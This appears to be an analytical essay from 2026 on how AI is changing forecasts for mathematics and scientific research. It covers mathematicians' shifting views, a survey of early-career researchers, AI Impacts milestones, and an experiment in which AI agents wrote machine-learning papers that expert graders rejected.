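In *Mathematics and AI* (2026), Leslie Ann Goldberg, who works on mathematics and theoretical computer science at Oxford, expects solutions by AI to dominate mathematics for about 20 years, after which further progress will need new ideas from people. She says she did not predict AI's recent success and did not believe in it until she saw it for herself at the end of July 2026.

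Others changed their minds just as quickly. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin called AI useful mainly for writing and transcription in an interview published in December 2025. By the following August, he said that the best models surpassed him on some tasks. In May 2026, Geordie Williamson of the University of Sydney still thought he needed several slides to persuade mathematicians that language models could sometimes help with research. Four months later, in *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026), he found it incredible that he had thought this necessary. A survey of mathematicians from early 2026 would probably have been out of date by the autumn.

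### Three claims that people confuse

Tsimerman and Deng disagree less than they seem to, because people who discuss the future of mathematics often treat three separate claims as one. The claims are that AI will prove hard theorems, that it will choose worthwhile questions and build theories (inventing the definitions and frameworks that later work depends on), and that human mathematicians will no longer be needed. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

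| Mathematician | Will AI prove hard theorems? | Will AI choose questions and build theories? | Will mathematicians become unnecessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsimerman | Yes, very soon | Sees no good reason to rule it out | The profession will not survive in its present form |
| Gowers | Yes | Yes, at some point | Possibly, but they should try to keep their expertise alive |
| Avigad | Yes, soon | AI is moving in that direction | No, if they adapt |
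| Litt | Yes, probably by 2030 | Partly, since his bet requires independent research | Unlikely, but a real danger |
| Goldberg | It already does | Not now, and probably never | No |
| Deng | It will do the technical details | No, people will do this | No |
| Tao | Assumes so for the sake of argument | Leaves this for a separate analysis | No |

#### Proving hard theorems

Few well-known mathematicians now deny that AI can prove hard theorems. The best reason for caution is that most of the evidence comes from companies that want publicity. Tao notes that they announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much help the AI had from people.

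This objection is weaker against tests that outsiders control. In the second round of First Proof, experts refereed solutions from four AI systems, and Tao reports that seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution.

#### Choosing questions and building theories

Andreas Thom makes the most specific argument that people still do the theory-building. His 2016 and 2019 papers with Gábor Kun left a gap that OpenAI's model filled in the summer of 2026 by finding a non-sofic group, an infinite structure that no finite one can approximate. Thom and Kun quickly published a simpler version that built on the result. Thom told The Washington Post that the AI had solved the problem in a very clever way, but that the new concepts emerged when people worked on its proof.

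Goldberg has a more general explanation of what AI can and can't do. AI systems have taken in all past mathematical work, which no person could read, so they can solve many open problems with ideas that already exist. Goldberg expects the problems left after this "mop up" to need new ideas. In *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, Schneier (August 2026) similarly described AI's results as either counterexamples or new uses of known techniques.

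This would explain AI's successes so far, but it doesn't show that AI will never produce a new idea. Human mathematicians also build theories largely from earlier ones, and it is hard to say when a combination of old ideas becomes a new one.

Tsimerman replies that people keep changing their claims about what AI will never do. They first said that AI could speak but would never do mathematics, then that it could do competition problems but never research. Borcherds made the same argument to Epoch AI about chess, recalling strong players who were sure that computers would soon stop improving. These examples give good reason to distrust confident claims about a limit, but they can't prove that there isn't one. Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, told Understanding AI that the evidence so far fits either outcome.

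One practical reason to expect theory-building to come later is that it is harder to reward in training. A company can train a model by rewarding correct proofs, because a program can check a formal proof automatically, but no program can check whether a definition is a good one, and mathematicians may take decades to find out. Litt listed "unclear rewards" as an obstacle in July 2025, though he thought companies might soon overcome some of the obstacles on his list.

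*From Solvers to Research* describes a test proposed by the number theorist Peter Sarnak. Researchers would give an AI system the elementary statement of the Ramanujan conjecture, withhold all outside data and theory, and ask it to decide whether the conjecture is true. Pierre Deligne proved it in the 1970s using a large body of theory that other mathematicians had built, so the AI would have to reinvent that theory or find a way around it. Success would be very strong evidence that AI can build theories, but failure would be little evidence that it can't, since mathematicians took more than half a century to prove the conjecture.

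Deng expects mathematicians to supply the theories and AI to fill in technical details, but adds that as AI improves, "we'll redefine what are technical details". This makes his forecast hard to test, because if people count whatever AI can do as a technical detail, the forecast stays true until AI can do everything.

#### Whether anyone will need mathematicians

Gowers makes the best case that AI could leave people with nothing to do. He suggests that mathematicians might select interesting results from a vast amount of AI-generated work and explain them in books. He then asks why a future version of ChatGPT couldn't learn a reader's tastes and background and write the ideal book for that person. The same question applies to almost any job people might propose for themselves.

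The usual answer is that mathematicians want to understand mathematics, and nobody else can do that for them. Tao says that once a proof is found, someone has to verify it and explain it clearly, and then other mathematicians have to absorb it and work it into the textbooks. He thinks AI can help with much of this, but that acceptance by other mathematicians is inherently slow and human. Litt once imagined a library containing a proof of every theorem, with excellent guides. He thought mathematicians would be thrilled and would immediately start asking questions.

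This is a good argument that mathematics would still be worth doing, but it doesn't show that anyone would pay for it. Avigad points out that universities employ mathematicians largely to teach, much of it to students of subjects such as engineering and business. If AI solves those students' problems, their departments may stop asking for the courses. He takes little comfort from the survival of professional chess, because schools don't make every child study chess and few people can earn a living by teaching it.

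People might also lose interest. William Thurston, a Fields medalist, wrote in 1994 that he had proved theorems about structures called foliations so quickly, and explained them so poorly, that other mathematicians left the field. AI could have this effect on many fields at once. At the August meeting, Litt gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" about a future in which human expertise disappears. He considers this unlikely, but thinks mathematicians need to act to prevent it. Gowers shares this fear, and compares the result to a pandemic that kills every mathematician but leaves their papers intact.

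### The survey of early-career mathematicians

In the autumn of 2026, three mathematicians at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed graduate students and postdocs, who lack the job security of tenured professors. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026) covers responses from 268 people at nearly 60 institutions. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Most worked in the United States, and most gave pure mathematics as their main area.

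The survey grew out of an earlier one for MIT graduate students. The team ran it as a Google form from 17 September to 8 October and asked colleagues at other universities to pass it on, often through departmental email lists. It also spread by word of mouth and through group chats for conferences and workshops. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so its response rate can't be calculated.

The form had 18 multiple-choice questions and space for comments. Many concerned the present, such as how much respondents used AI in their research and whether they enjoyed it. The questions about the future asked:

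- whether respondents had considered changing their career plans because of AI
- whether they had become more or less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the last couple of months
- whether AI would make it harder or easier to get a tenure-track job
- whether they would still want a career in mathematics if "proof digestion", or helping people understand proofs that a program had already checked, became the main creative task
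- which possible problems for the field worried them significantly

The team was most struck that 69.9% of the people who answered the question, about 186 of 266, said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics. This figure doesn't show how much their plans had changed, because someone whose chance of staying fell from 90% to 85% would count the same as someone who had almost decided to leave. The question also didn't cover the cause. AI was probably the main one for many, but some respondents commented that the job market was already poor.

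Brandenberger and colleagues warn that the survey "should not be seen as a rigorous scientific data collection effort". They say their own opinions may have influenced the questions and whom they contacted. People worried about AI may also have been more likely to respond. Timing matters too, because the form opened nine days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, and almost all the responses came in before the company released its 722 manuscripts.

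The survey had no question about when AI would reach any milestone, so nobody can compare its answers with the AI Impacts forecasts. One respondent complained that it also had no question about how competent people thought AI was, and called AI "deeply incompetent at original research". Another said AI had freed them to think about the big picture and which problems to pose, but might overtake them at that too "in the next year or so".

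Several commenters brought up money. One expected a university to choose $2,000 of AI use over a postdoc at $40,000 a year. Another suspected that the people promoting proof digestion already had tenure, and doubted that anyone would fund it on a large scale.

### Who is in a good position to judge

Knowing the mathematics helps people judge how much AI has achieved. Before he changed his forecast, Litt said in an Epoch AI interview, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that the open problems AI had solved were about as hard as easy or medium Olympiad problems. Someone who knew only that the problems had been open could have greatly overestimated the achievement.

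But mathematicians who know how good AI is today may not know how fast it is improving. Burnham thinks they often comment on current systems without considering where the trend might lead. Many have also seen only the public versions of these systems. A mathematician who tried a weak model in 2025 and gave up would have a poor basis for a forecast.

*Navigating the AI crisis* (2026), a guide for mathematics students, observes that staff of AI start-ups, who gain if AI sounds powerful, are vastly over-represented among people who announce the end of human mathematics. Mathematicians' own interests could also bias them, in either direction. A professor might want to believe that the most prestigious part of the job is safe, while a student who fears for a career might overrate the threat. Tao warns that people sometimes confuse whether a claim about AI is true with whether they want it to be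 true.

Forecasts that go against the forecaster's own interests deserve extra weight. Litt expects to lose his bet. Gowers would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years, and would have preferred slower progress. Tsimerman's case is less clear because he now has a tie to OpenAI, but he says he is using the attention from his medal to direct people into AI safety.

Even so, the views of a few famous people don't show what the whole profession expects. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at the Congress, from prominent professors to new graduate students, and many were optimistic about AI's effect on their own work in the near future. *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), which followed a workshop on the subject, also advises caution about simple generalizations, because mathematicians disagree even about what they value.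 Someone could find out what mathematicians expect by asking a random sample of authors from the top mathematics journals the AI Impacts theorem question in its original wording.

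## Forecasts about scientific research and how they are faring

AI Impacts also asked its 2023 respondents about three research tasks outside mathematics: writing a machine-learning paper, replicating one, and working out the physical laws of a simulated world. Respondents expected AI to do all three before it could routinely prove publishable theorems. By late 2026, AI agents could write the code and run the experiments that machine-learning research needs, but experts rejected the results in the closest test of the paper-writing task. None of the 39 survey tasks involves a laboratory, so the survey provides little information about chemistry or biology.

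### The tasks and their dates

In the paper-writing task, a system receives a one-sentence description of a research question in machine learning. Without more human input, it must carry out a study that helps to answer the question and write a paper "of a quality that could be accepted" at a leading conference. In the replication task, it must repeat unaided a study from such a conference, to the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers try to reproduce published results.

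In the virtual-world task, the system spends time in a simulated world and then writes down the differential equations that govern it. In the question's example, the system could experiment with a ball in a game engine that follows Newton's laws exactly, then output the laws of motion.

The table also includes the full automation of the job of AI researcher. The last column assumes exponential curves, as before.

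| Milestone | 2016 | 2022 | Years to a 50% chance in 2023 | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a machine-learning paper | Not asked | Not asked | 19 (2042) | 10% |
| Replicate a machine-learning study | Not asked | Not asked | 12 (2035) | 16% |
| Find the laws of a virtual world | Less than 30 years | Chart only | 12 (2035) | 16% |
| Automate the job of AI researcher | Later than in 2023 | Later than in 2023 | More than 24 (after 2047) | Less than 8% |

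Press coverage of the 2024 survey, such as Portfolio's report, gives no dates for these milestones. Grace and colleagues report that AI researcher was the only one of the four named occupations with an earlier forecast date in 2023 than in 2016. Among people asked for a number of years, about one in ten skipped the question about AI researchers, more than skipped any other question in the survey.

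The respondents are better placed to judge the paper-writing task than the mathematical ones, because all of them had recently published at a leading AI venue and knew what such a paper involves. Unfamiliarity with the work would therefore not explain a large error in their forecast date.

### Writing a machine-learning paper

In the summer of 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The papers were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. The researchers who wrote the two original papers had spent months on these questions, and they graded the agents' papers as if reviewing for a conference.

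The main runs used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for running experiments, and web access. The authors scored one paper 2 out of 6 ("reject") and the other 1 ("strong reject").

The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on logistical matters such as a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven study coauthors who made a prediction had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents' performance does fit an older forecast by the researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), who thought engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas.

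The agents' initial ideas were also reasonable and resembled the original authors' own, but the agents ran into trouble when they tested them. Each agent first tested its most ambitious idea on a small dataset that it had picked by hand or generated, and gave the idea up when the test failed. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other agent tried a few signals from inside the model and concluded that no such signal could work, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap".

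More money would probably not have helped, since both agents left over half of their model budget unspent. They could also consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision and raised many of the objections that the human experts raised later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but they needed better experiments.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written them, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. But both papers exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without a review. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model failed in almost all the same ways.

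The survey counts a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could build a suitable system within a year, so these failures don't show that the task is infeasible. Kirgis and colleagues deliberately used general-purpose software not tailored to the questions. NPR estimated that OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem cost at least 2,000 times as much as each agent's $3,000. Companies have since released stronger models, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

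#### AI-written papers that passed review

Reviewers have already accepted papers written largely by AI. Kirgis and colleagues list two from 2025. The company Sakana submitted three papers by its AI Scientist-v2 system to a workshop at the ICLR conference. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and Sakana withdrew it, as agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that its system Zochi had a paper accepted at the main ACL conference, which covers language research. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

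The paper-writing task, unlike the theorem task, does not include the word "routinely", so one good paper might be enough to meet it. Zochi's paper comes close, but the human help counts against it.

Acceptance is also a noisy measure of quality. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process. A company can exploit this by submitting many papers and announcing only the acceptances. If each of 20 weak papers has a 5% chance of getting in by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one is accepted.

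The grading by Kirgis and colleagues is therefore more informative than an acceptance, even though it wasn't blind. AI's ability to do the paper-writing task remains unproven, as one would expect from the 2023 forecast after three years.

### Replicating studies and finding laws

Replication needs less judgement than original research, because the published study supplies the question, the method and a result to compare with. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment already did much of the work that replication requires. They supplied code to reproduce every result in their own papers. One of them repeated its experiments on a second model, got a result that seemed to reverse its conclusion, and traced the reversal to a statistical error.

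Reproducing someone else's study is harder, since papers often leave out details that matter. An AI review of one agent's paper criticized it for relying on the agent's own versions of other researchers' methods. CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents can reproduce published computational studies, but it gives them the original code and data, which makes the task much easier than rebuilding a study from its written description.

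AI can probably do the replication task now, or could within a year if a leading laboratory tried. A convincing test would use new papers whose authors had not yet released their code, and have those authors judge the replications.

The difficulty of the virtual-world task depends largely on the world. Suppose the system drops a ball and records that it has fallen a total of 5, 20, 45 and 80 centimeters after successive tenths of a second. The ball covers 5, 15, 25 and 35 centimeters in the four intervals, an increase of 10 centimeters each time. A steady increase means constant acceleration, here 10 meters per second squared, so the equation is d²y/dt² = 10, where y is the distance fallen in meters.

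Programs have long been able to fit equations to clean measurements like these. Deciding what to measure is harder, particularly when several forces act at once or something important is invisible. The survey question does not specify how complicated the world should be. A language model could also recognize a falling ball and recite Newton's laws from memory, without discovering them. A fairer test would use invented laws, such as gravity that gets weaker as a ball spins faster. Current systems would probably succeed in a simple world of this kind, but that would be weak evidence of how they would do in one as messy as a real laboratory.

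### The job of AI researcher

The strongest claims about automating AI research come from the companies trying to do it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

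In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The companies also have an interest in how these claims sound. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page system card, which describes the model and its risks, doesn't mention this.

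Even if Anthropic's figure is accurate, research has not necessarily sped up by a similar amount. If the 26% is a share of working time and Claude does its part instantly, people would still need as long as before for the other 74%, so the work as a whole would go at most about 35% faster.

OpenAI's claim is also compatible with the rejection of the NeurIPS papers. The agents made poor decisions about which evidence would settle a question and when to abandon an approach, and an intern with a well-defined task doesn't have to make those decisions. The survey's standard for the occupation is higher still, since machines would have to do the whole job. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about two decades before the survey's date, although this may not mean a system that could replace its staff.

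#### Disagreement about what comes next

People at the leading AI companies tend to expect faster progress than people outside them. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and those in academia were more skeptical of explosive growth than those at companies. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks.

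The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) shows a similar gap. Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading laboratories do. LEAP's 23% figure for rapid progress by 2030 is less useful here, because it concerns a panel vote on AI progress in general.

Forecasters have also estimated how much AI might speed up its own development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which they estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters. It rose to 18%, presumably among the superforecasters, when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

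The AI Impacts respondents had similar doubts about technology as a whole. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance within thirty years.

One reason may be that research depends on computing power as well as researchers. Respondents estimated how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with half as much of various inputs. In their estimates, halving the fall in computing costs slowed progress the most, while halving researchers' effort was among the changes that slowed it least. Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood this question, because so many answered 0% or 100%. But if the respondents were right, a laboratory with unlimited automated researchers would soon lack the computing power to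 run all their experiments.

### Why mathematics may be a poor guide to laboratory science

A mathematician or an AI system can test an idea by trying to prove it, and a program can check a formal proof using only a computer. A biologist who thinks a protein slows tumor growth has to grow cells or treat animals and wait for the results. If checking a proof takes a minute, one computer can check 1,440 in a day. A scientist would need 1,440 sets of equipment to run that many day-long experiments in the same time.

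This affects training as well as research, because a company can reward a model for millions of correct proofs but not easily for millions of successful experiments on mice.

Machine learning lies between the two. Its experiments run on computers but still take time. In the personas study, each repetition of one set of tests took about seven hours on a graphics processor, and a final attempt to rescue the paper took nine hours on three processors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers can wait a long time to learn whether a change has improved a model, and often have to work towards ambiguous goals.

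Mathematics and experimental science also differ in whether failed attempts can be ignored. A proof can be correct no matter how many attempts failed before it, so OpenAI could put about 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and ignore the failures. An experimental result is weaker evidence if it was picked from many attempts. Scientists often accept a result if chance alone would produce one like it less than 5% of the time. If agents tested 1,000 useless drugs by this standard, about 50 would appear to work, and anyone who saw only those 50 results would be misled.

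Negative results need similar care. One of the NeurIPS agents treated a handful of failed tests as evidence that a whole approach was hopeless, which is close to concluding that a conjecture is false because a few attempts to prove it failed. A proof checker would immediately reject such an argument, but no program can reliably do the same for experimental evidence. The agents' experiments needed no laboratory, so faster equipment alone would not have prevented these errors.

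### Whether better reasoning carries over

The opposing view is that mathematics and science draw on many of the same abilities. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI can improve at least as much again as it did between GPT-2 and GPT-4 before scaling reaches its limits, and that this is fairly likely to produce models that surpass the best human researchers in "basically every important cognitive domain". Such models could choose better experiments, and so need fewer of them.

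The paper also cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. It has predicted more than 200 million structures, which would arguably have taken millions of researcher-years to determine by experiment. This is good evidence that AI can replace some slow laboratory work, but weaker evidence that skill at mathematics carries over to scientific research, because AlphaFold is a specialized system that learned from structures scientists had spent decades measuring.

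The results from machine learning partly support the argument. General-purpose models now read the literature, suggest sensible hypotheses, write the code and analyze the data, as chemists and biologists must also do. They have not yet shown good judgement about evidence, and it is unclear how soon they will. The AI reviewer in the NeurIPS experiment correctly identified many of the faults, which suggests that companies could use such reviewers to train better researchers. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have recognized a good one.

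Forecasts for science should therefore change less than the mathematical results of 2026 might suggest. The case for changing them is strongest for theoretical work and research done entirely on computers, and weakest where each test of an idea takes months. A more direct way to compare mathematics with laboratory science would be to give the same model a question from each that had taken specialists about a year, with technicians to run any experiments it requested. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Ahmed and colleagues have begun something similar in the natural sciences by asking experts to compare AI-written papers with published ones. An agent might have been able to find the answers, though, because the originals were already public.
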